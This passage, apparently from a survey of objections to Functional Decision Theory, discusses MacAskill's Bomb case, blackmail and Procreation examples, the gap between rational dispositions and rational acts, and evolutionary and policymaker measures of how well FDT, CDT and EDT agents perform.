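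FDT's recommendations need not switch, as the eye-colour case shows, because an agent who looks only at the process is still not responding to the participant's decision function. But MacAskill has a version of this objection that is harder to answer, in which the process becomes more complicated and more like a predictor in many tiny steps. FDT's recommendation must change at some step, and it is implausible that such a small physical difference could determine what is rational.

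A reply is available if dependence comes in degrees. Let *q* be the probability that the forecast depends on the agent's function. Otherwise, the box is full with probability *c* whatever her function returns. The expected payoffs are:

One box: $1,000,000 × [*q* + *c*(1 − *q*)]

Two boxes: $1,000,000 × *c*(1 − *q*) + $1,000

One-boxing is better when *q* is above 0.1%. As *q* goes from 0 to 1, the advantage of one-boxing rises smoothly from −$1,000 to $999,000. The advice changes where both options are worth the same, so a tiny difference in *q* near that point costs the agent almost nothing. EDT's advice changes in a similar way when the predictor's accuracy passes 50.05%.

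*Cheating Death in Damascus* allows for this kind of uncertainty by letting the agent assign probabilities to several graphs. But an agent who knew every physical detail of the process might still not know whether the forecast depended on her function. If there is no fact about that, *q* is not the probability of anything, and she cannot do the smooth calculation.

### Which results depend on the disputed conditional

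FDT's advice is clearest when the other party is an exact copy or a faithful simulation of the agent. Levinstein and Soares require any future theory of counterpossibles to make all instances of a function change together. Given that requirement, an FDT agent cooperates with her exact twin and refuses to pay a blackmailer who has simulated her faithfully.

An agent who follows functional decision theory has to use numbers that nobody has explained how to find when the other party is only similar to her. She should cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma if the chance that both choices come from the same function is above one third, but to estimate that chance she needs a way to tell whether two people's functions are the same. The argument that a small minority of refusers can protect a whole population from blackmail has the same gap, because each refuser has to know whose refusals depend on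 the same function as hers. Yudkowsky and Soares's ten voters likewise need to know whose votes depend on the same function.

Program games avoid the problem. Row has to work out what Column's program would do if she submitted a different program. Column's program is a fixed text that determines a response to every program it might read, so the question has an ordinary answer, and Row's choice of program causes the response. The programs don't need the disputed conditional either. An ε-grounded FairBot runs its opponent, while FairBot searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate. Neither evaluates what would happen if its own code returned something else. The argument from Löb's theorem does use a conditional, that if a proof of cooperation exists, the programs cooperate, but this follows from their code.

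The objection also doesn't apply to policies that respond to a measured similarity score, since the players only need to know how the score would change if they submitted a different policy. It doesn't apply to recursive joint simulation either, because the players' reason to cooperate there is causal.

Deterrence by commitment doesn't depend on FDT, since a CDT agent would also bind herself to refuse before the blackmailer makes his forecast. The disputed conditional matters for a target who made no commitment and has already received the blackmail letter. FDT can justify her refusal only if it specifies what would have happened if her decision function had returned "pay".

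## The objection that its advice is irrational

Even where FDT's advice is clear, several critics think it is sometimes plainly irrational, because an FDT agent may knowingly choose an option that is worse for her than another.

### The Bomb case

William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* gives the best-known example. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb, and taking it will burn her slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated her to find out which box she would take. If the simulation took Right, the predictor put a bomb in Left, and otherwise put nothing there. The predictor errs only once in a trillion trillion cases. In a note, the predictor explains that it forecast Right and therefore put a bomb in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict her choices again.

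CDT and EDT agents pay the $100 and live. An FDT agent asks what her decision function should return. If it returns "Right", she loses $100. If it returns "Left", the predictor almost certainly foresees this and leaves the box empty, so she pays nothing and runs a one in 10^24 risk of burning to death. If she values her life at *L* dollars, "Left" is the better output when

*L*/10^24 < 100, or equivalently *L* < 10^26.

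If the FDT agent values her survival at $1,000,000, as Parfit's hitchhiker did, the expected cost of the risk is a billionth of a billionth of a dollar. She therefore takes Left, although she can see the bomb.

MacAskill considers this much less plausible than the worst advice that CDT or EDT gives. He argues that it violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who knows for certain what each option will bring should choose the one with the highest utility. A critic might object that nobody should be completely certain what a box contains, but MacAskill answers that a similar principle would apply to an agent who is almost certain.

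FDT also violates this principle in cases other than Bomb. Under FDT, a hitchhiker who has reached the city still pays the driver, and someone who sees that both boxes are full still leaves the $1,000 behind. Anyone who thinks the hitchhiker should pay must therefore reject the principle, and needs another explanation of what is wrong with taking Left.

Some defenders of FDT test Guaranteed Payoffs with an ordinary bet. Suppose an agent wins $2 if a fair coin lands heads and owes $1 if it lands tails, but can refuse to pay after seeing the result. The other party bets only with people he predicts will pay. An agent who would pay gains 50 cents per bet on average. An agent who follows Guaranteed Payoffs would refuse to pay after losing, so he won't bet with her. But paying may seem right here because people feel obliged to pay their debts, and the agent in Bomb has no such obligation.

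### Replies to the Bomb case

MacAskill does not specify what the simulated agent saw, and a commenter on his critique pointed out that this matters. If the predictor showed the simulation an empty Left box, the best policy is to take Left if it is empty and Right if Left contains a bomb. The simulation then takes Left, and the predictor leaves Left empty. If the predictor errs and the real agent sees a bomb in Left, she takes Right, pays $100 and lives.

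The objection therefore requires a predictor who shows the simulation a bomb and observes what it does. An agent who expects to take Left can then argue that she is almost certainly the simulation, since the real agent would hardly ever see a bomb. That reply depends on the earlier assumptions about copies, including that a copy cares what happens to the original.

Abram Demski, replying to MacAskill, accepted the advice to take Left and denied that it is bizarre. He argued that anyone who poses a decision problem should specify how agents come to face it, and should judge the agents across all the ways that process can turn out. Of a trillion trillion agents who would take Left, about one burns to death and each of the others saves $100. Taking Left is the better policy before anyone sees a box, given the problem's own probabilities.

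MacAskill had objected that this standard ignores what people learn. Suppose someone expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but has since tasted both and prefers hummus. He argued that, judged by her earlier beliefs, she should choose avocado. Demski answered that a policy can depend on what she learns, so even by her earlier beliefs, the best policy is to choose whichever sandwich she turns out to prefer. This gives the same result as updating on the evidence, because no predictor is acting on what she would do in the other case. The two approaches give different results only in problems such as Bomb and the transparent boxes.

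Other defenders compare Bomb to a lottery. Nobody should pay $100 for a one in a trillion trillion chance of $1 million, and they argue that this advice would still be right if a critic stipulated that the ticket was going to win. But the agent in Bomb knows about the bomb, while a lottery buyer doesn't know that her ticket will win. If she did know, she should buy it.

*Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* describes a predictor that puts everyone into a deep sleep and wakes only those it predicts will painfully cut off a leg thirty years later, for no further benefit. The predictions are 99.9% accurate, and waking up is very good for people. An FDT agent wakes up, lives for thirty years and then cuts off her leg. Unlike the bomb case, this one doesn't depend on a rare mistake, because almost every FDT agent who wakes has to cut off her leg, whereas hardly any ever see the bomb. The structure is the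 same as in Parfit's hitchhiker, but the agent's loss is greater and no one else gains from it.

Heighn, who defends FDT, accepted similar advice about a predictor who creates only people who will cut off their legs. Heighn argued that the agent's decision procedure also runs in the predictor's head, where refusing would prevent her creation. In *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, omnizoid replied that an agent makes decisions only after she exists, when nothing she does can make it true that she never existed.

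### Blackmail and Procreation

Schwarz makes the same complaint about blackmail. Suppose an agent can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting refusals but not infallible, and the agent is certain she will never face a similar situation again. FDT still recommends refusing. Schwarz thinks she would be insane not to pay, because she can no longer avoid the threat. But he admits that this is "not much of an objection", since neither side can prove its verdict from premises the other accepts.

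His other example, Procreation, concerns a man deciding whether to have children. He knows that having them would make his life miserable. He also has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, there is a significant chance he would never have been born, and he would much rather live miserably than not exist.

Suppose a childless life is worth 100 to him, a miserable life with children 90, and not existing 0. Let *q* be the probability that his father's choice came from the same function as his own, and suppose he would have been born anyway if it did not. FDT then values having children at 90 and not having them at 100(1 − *q*). It therefore recommends having children if *q* is above 10%, even though he already exists and would be happier without them.

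In Bomb, an agent benefits from being disposed to take Left, because the predictor examines her. The son in Procreation gains nothing from his disposition, because his father chose before the son had any disposition. An engineer who wanted to give this son the best life would make him a CDT agent.

Omnizoid quotes Heighn as saying that the Procreation problem is unfair because it punishes people for following FDT rather than for what they choose. Omnizoid answers that the son could do better by following CDT and not having children. Heighn replies that the son can choose whether to have children, but not whether to follow CDT.

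The complaint about unfairness no longer applies if the example treats all theories alike. Suppose each father follows the same theory as his son. A son who follows CDT would choose not to have children, so his father probably made the same choice, and few such sons exist. If those who are never born count as 0, CDT sons get 100(1 − *q*) on average and FDT sons get 90. FDT sons therefore do better on average when *q* is above 10%, but among sons who exist, those who follow CDT are happier.

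A commenter on Schwarz's post argued that the example is inconsistent, because each ancestor had children only to secure his own existence, and this chain of reasons has no beginning. Schwarz replied that he did not mean the father's choice to match the son's with certainty, so an earlier ancestor may have reasoned differently.

### Good dispositions and irrational acts

Many decision theorists say of such cases that it can be good to be the kind of agent who does something even when doing it is irrational. Gibbard and Harper drew this conclusion from Newcomb's problem in 1978. If a predictor richly rewards people whose irrational choices it foresees, they argued, irrational people will be rich. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagined a man who takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that an armed robber can gain nothing by threatening him. It is rational for the man to take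 the drug even though what he then does under its influence is irrational. Parfit later made the same point with the story of the two islanders.

Schwarz calls it "standard lore" that being irrational is sometimes an advantage. On this view, FDT's defenders wrongly infer that certain acts are rational from the fact that being disposed to perform them is advantageous.

MacAskill argues that a standard for right acts need not be the procedure people should use to decide. He compares this to chess, where checkmate determines who wins, but a player who wants to win follows rules of thumb, such as not bringing the queen out too early. He proposes judging acts, characters, rules and everything else separately by their expected effects, an approach he calls global CDT. On this view, defecting in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma can be the right act even when the right kind of person to be is one who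 cooperates, for instance because others can tell what kind of person one is.

Heighn denies that an act and the decision procedure behind it can be judged differently. Doing something requires a procedure that produces it, so if the act is wise, the procedure must be wise too. Omnizoid thinks this assumes what is in dispute, and imagines a demon who tortures only very rational people. Being very rational would plainly make people worse off in that world. Heighn's argument shows that the act can't occur without the procedure, but it doesn't show that the two have the same effects, because a predictor can respond to the procedure before the act takes place.

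Schwarz adds that FDT sometimes recommends an act because of situations in which the agent never performs it. For example, it recommends refusing blackmail because a disposition to refuse can keep blackmailers away. That makes sense as a reason to have the disposition, but it is less obviously a reason to refuse once the blackmailer's letter has arrived.

Different preferences may give an agent much the same protection. Schwarz gives the example of two prisoners, Twinky and her clone, who get 5 years each if both confess and 1 year each if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets 10 years. Suppose Twinky minds her clone's time in prison as much as her own. If the clone stays silent, they serve 2 years in total if Twinky is silent and 10 if she confesses. If the clone confesses, they serve 10 either way. Silence is never worse by Twinky's standards, so she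 can stay silent even if she follows CDT.

Similarly, a CDT agent who would rather ruin a blackmailer than pay him will refuse, and blackmailers who can foresee this will leave her alone. To design a successful agent for a world like ours, Schwarz would build a CDT agent that cares about others. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such problems practically never arise.

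Pride is a cruder defence than FDT. A proud agent refuses to pay even a blackmailer who threatens everybody, so she suffers harm without preventing any threats, whereas an FDT agent would pay him. But the proud agent at least gets the outcome she prefers, while an FDT agent who refuses a mistaken threat ends up with an outcome she likes less than paying.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a correct theory should recommend its own use. This is also an argument against separating good dispositions from rational acts. CDT fails this test, but FDT does not always pass it either. MacAskill imagines a world in which people burn FDT's followers at the stake. In that world, an FDT agent who could change her theory before anyone examined her would do so.

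The philosopher Calum McNamara says he has proved that no "suppositional" decision theory is self-recommending. The term usually means a theory in which an agent ranks options by supposing each one in turn, as in CDT and EDT. An FDT agent supposes outputs of a function rather than acts, so whether the result covers FDT depends on how McNamara defines the class. If it does, CDT's failure to recommend itself is no reason to prefer FDT, because FDT fails in the same way.

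### Whether FDT agents get more utility

Yudkowsky and Soares rest their case mainly on the claim that FDT agents get more of what they want. MacAskill finds several different versions of this claim in their paper. Sometimes they compare how much agents get over their lives, sometimes the average result of facing one dilemma repeatedly, and sometimes outcomes in possible worlds other than the agent's own. The choice of measure can change which theory wins, as it does for the transparent boxes with a 99% accurate predictor:

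| | FDT agents | CDT agents |
|---|---|---|
| Share who see two full boxes | 99% | 1% |
| Payoff if both boxes are full | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Payoff if one box is empty | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Average over everyone | $990,010 | $11,000 |

CDT agents do at least as well as FDT agents in any given situation, but they usually face worse situations. Schwarz accepts that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population. He thinks it is somewhat better to judge a theory by how well its choices turn out across many decision problems, regardless of how the agents came to face them. Selfish CDT agents generally do better by that test, though he admits he cannot prove it is the right one.

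FDT's defenders also restrict their claim to "fair" problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the dilemma. This excludes a case in which a government tortures everyone who believes in FDT, since no choice could help the victims. But as MacAskill points out, Yudkowsky and Soares concede in a footnote that they cannot define "fair" precisely.

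*Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* presents a harder case, in which a predictor gives an agent $1,000,000 if she would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and nothing if she would take only one. Here two-boxers, rather than one-boxers, end up rich. The essay argues that Newcomb's problem is unfair in the same way, because it also ties money to how the agent would choose.

An FDT agent can sometimes win this $1,000,000 prize. Suppose she knows about it before she faces Newcomb's problem, and both predictors are perfect. One-boxing would bring her $1,000,000 from the boxes and no prize. Two-boxing would bring her $1,000 from the boxes plus the prize, or $1,001,000 in total, so she takes both boxes. However, if the prize depends on what she would do in a Newcomb problem without a prize, she doesn't receive it and a CDT agent does.

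Defenders can call this second version unfair, because the prize depends on her behaviour in a different dilemma. That reply protects their claim but narrows it, because people often decide how to treat someone by considering how she would behave in other situations, and FDT's supposed advantage would not extend to those cases.

Schwarz also asks what it means for an outcome to "depend" on behaviour. If it means that the behaviour is evidence about the outcome, EDT will often do best. If it means what a causal decision theorist would mean, Newcomb's problem is itself unfair, since the outcome also depends on what is already in the opaque box. Schwarz finds a reading on which FDT does better in many fair problems, though not all, but he thinks that reading is tailored to FDT. *Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* similarly argues that no theory can prove itself right by citing its own measure, since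 CDT agents get the most utility from what their acts cause, EDT agents from what their acts indicate, and FDT agents from what depends on their algorithms.

The essay also claims that EDT agents end up best off in the smoking lesion problem, because people who don't smoke are less likely to have the lesion. But if the lesion doesn't affect which theory people follow, EDT agents have the lesion as often as everyone else, and they miss the pleasure of smoking.

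### Two attempts to measure performance

One way to avoid this problem is to ask what would happen if somebody changed the theory people follow. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, imagines a policymaker who can teach a whole population to follow one theory. The best theory is the one that would give the population the highest average utility. Sjölander proves that CDT does at least as well as EDT by this measure if the theory affects people's utility only through their acts and everyone correctly understands the problem.

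In Newcomb's problem, the theory can also affect utility through the predictor's forecast. Let *x* be the small prize and *z* the large one. Let *p*₁ be the probability that the predictor forecasts two-boxing if the policymaker teaches everyone EDT, and *p*₂ the probability if she teaches everyone CDT. The average payoffs are:

Everyone follows EDT and takes one box: *z*(1 − *p*₁)

Everyone follows CDT and takes both: *x* + *z*(1 − *p*₂)

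CDT is therefore better when *p*₂ − *p*₁ is less than *x*/*z*, which is 0.1% at the usual stakes. The difference *p*₂ − *p*₁ measures how strongly the forecast responds to what people learn, and it may be much smaller than the predictor's accuracy suggests. For example, suppose a predictor looks only at people's upbringing and expects half of them to take one box. Her forecasts may have been accurate before the policymaker intervened, but they do not change afterwards. People then average $500,000 if they all learn to take one box and $501,000 if they all learn to take both.

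Sjölander's result covers every theory that recommends the same choice to everyone, provided that the predictor treats theories alike if they recommend the same act. Sjölander doesn't test FDT by name, but it would earn what EDT earns where it recommends one box, and what CDT earns where it recommends both. In the previous section, an FDT agent took one box if the forecast had more than a 0.1% chance of depending on her decision function. If that chance equals *p*₂ − *p*₁, she makes the choice that the policymaker would want. This counts in FDT's favour, though it requires her to know the chance.

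The policymaker teaches people a theory before the predictor makes any forecast. If she taught them after the predictor had filled the boxes, her teaching could not change the forecast, and CDT would be the better theory to teach. A causal decision theorist can therefore accept Sjölander's result as advice about which theory to teach and still think that an agent in front of the boxes should take both.

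In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) tested FDT in a simulated population whose more successful members reproduced more often. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents got 7 each for mutual cooperation and 4 each for mutual defection. A defector who met a cooperator got 10, and the cooperator got 1. The population of 10,000 began with equal numbers of FDT agents, agents who always cooperated, and agents who always defected, whom Topper treated as CDT agents. Before choosing, each agent received a signal that identified the opponent's type correctly 90% of the time.

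The FDT agents cooperated when the signal identified another FDT agent and defected otherwise. In the first generation they averaged 6.8 points, compared with 6.1 for the defectors and 3.1 for the unconditional cooperators, and they later dominated the population. When the signal was at most 60% accurate, the FDT agents always defected and did no better than CDT agents. They began to win at about 65% accuracy.

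Topper also tried starting with a large majority of CDT agents. The few FDT agents seldom met one another, and CDT agents continued to outnumber them by about nine to one when no agents changed type at random. When agents occasionally did, the FDT agents became more common, started to cooperate when the groups were about equal, and eventually took over.

A second simulation used the transparent boxes, with prizes of 10,000 and 1,000 and a 99% accurate predictor. FDT agents had an expected payoff of 9,910 per round, compared with 1,100 for CDT agents, so FDT spread very quickly. It quickly took over in three of six further runs with random prizes and accuracies. If the predictor is too inaccurate for the larger prize to justify giving up the smaller one, FDT agents also take both boxes, so the two theories do equally well.

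These simulations illustrate the advantage of FDT's policies, but the Prisoner's Dilemma version assumes that agents cannot disguise their type. An agent that gave the same signals as an FDT agent but always defected would average 9.4 points against an FDT agent, while a real FDT agent would average 6.7. Such impostors would spread in a population of FDT agents. Topper included neither them nor CDT agents with the social preferences that Schwarz recommends. The results also concern which dispositions reproduce, and most critics of FDT already agree that FDT's dispositions can be useful.

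### Whether FDT answers a different question

Since the critics accept that such dispositions can be useful, the two sides may be answering different questions. A commenter on omnizoid's post suggested replacing the disputed word "rational" with "useful". On that reading, CDT identifies the most useful act in a given situation, while FDT identifies something closer to the most useful decision algorithm and recommends whatever act that algorithm produces.

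Some sympathisers treat FDT as a theory of commitment. Everyone agrees that it is worth binding oneself in advance to refuse blackmail. An agent could therefore resolve always to act as she would have wanted to bind herself to act. She would then pay the driver who saved her in the desert, and take Left in Bomb, without having to believe at the time that these acts are rational. It remains unclear what such a resolution should cover, and whether a person could keep it when facing a live bomb.

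This reading makes FDT's advice easier to accept but does not reproduce all of it. A resolution that an agent makes today cannot influence a predictor who studied her yesterday, and no resolution by the son in Procreation could influence his father. To act as FDT advises in these cases, an agent has to honour commitments that she never made and that could not have helped her if she had. A causal decision theorist has no reason to do this, so the disagreement about rational acts remains in exactly the cases where an agent has had no chance to commit.

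MacAskill also doubts that FDT is the right answer to what kind of agent to be or build. Nobody could constantly carry out the calculations that FDT, CDT or EDT requires, and he is glad to rely on rules of thumb instead. The best procedure for an AI system would depend on its computing resources and its environment. He expects the answer to be far messier than any of the three theories.

Yudkowsky and Soares intended more than this, since they presented FDT as a rival to CDT and EDT.

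### Where academic decision theorists stand

FDT has very little support among academic decision theorists. *Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* estimates that none of them accept it, though this figure is not based on a survey. The essay originally allowed for one, Ben Levinstein, but a later correction states that he does not accept FDT either.

*Cheating Death in Damascus*, by Levinstein and Soares, appeared in the *Journal of Philosophy* in 2020, so FDT has had at least one defence in a leading journal. An old, undated University of Illinois profile describes Levinstein as a proponent of FDT "on some days". His more recent work is more detached. The abstract of his 2024 paper on EDT, as listed on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, mentions FDT's flaws in passing. A 2026 paper, *Tickles, iteration, and habits*, compares what FDT, CDT and EDT recommend in variations of Newcomb's problem.

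Philosophers have taken related ideas more seriously. Schwarz notes that FDT closely resembles Gauthier's theory in *Morals by Agreement* and Justin Fisher's disposition-based decision theory, and he criticised Yudkowsky and Soares for mentioning neither. He had refereed their paper for a philosophy journal and recommended major revisions and resubmission, but the editors rejected the paper, which had already been through one round of revision.

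Schwarz thought FDT was false, but he often disagrees with papers that deserve to be published, and he had separate reasons for not recommending this one as it stood. He wanted a clearer account of how FDT works and how it relates to earlier theories. He also questioned the claim that FDT can easily adopt a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce, which derives the rule of maximising expected utility from simpler requirements on preferences and beliefs. Joyce's theorem assumes that an agent who supposes she will perform an act becomes certain that she performs it. But an FDT agent who supposes that her function returns "refuse" becomes nearly certain that no blackmailer will write to her, and so that she will have nothing to refuse.
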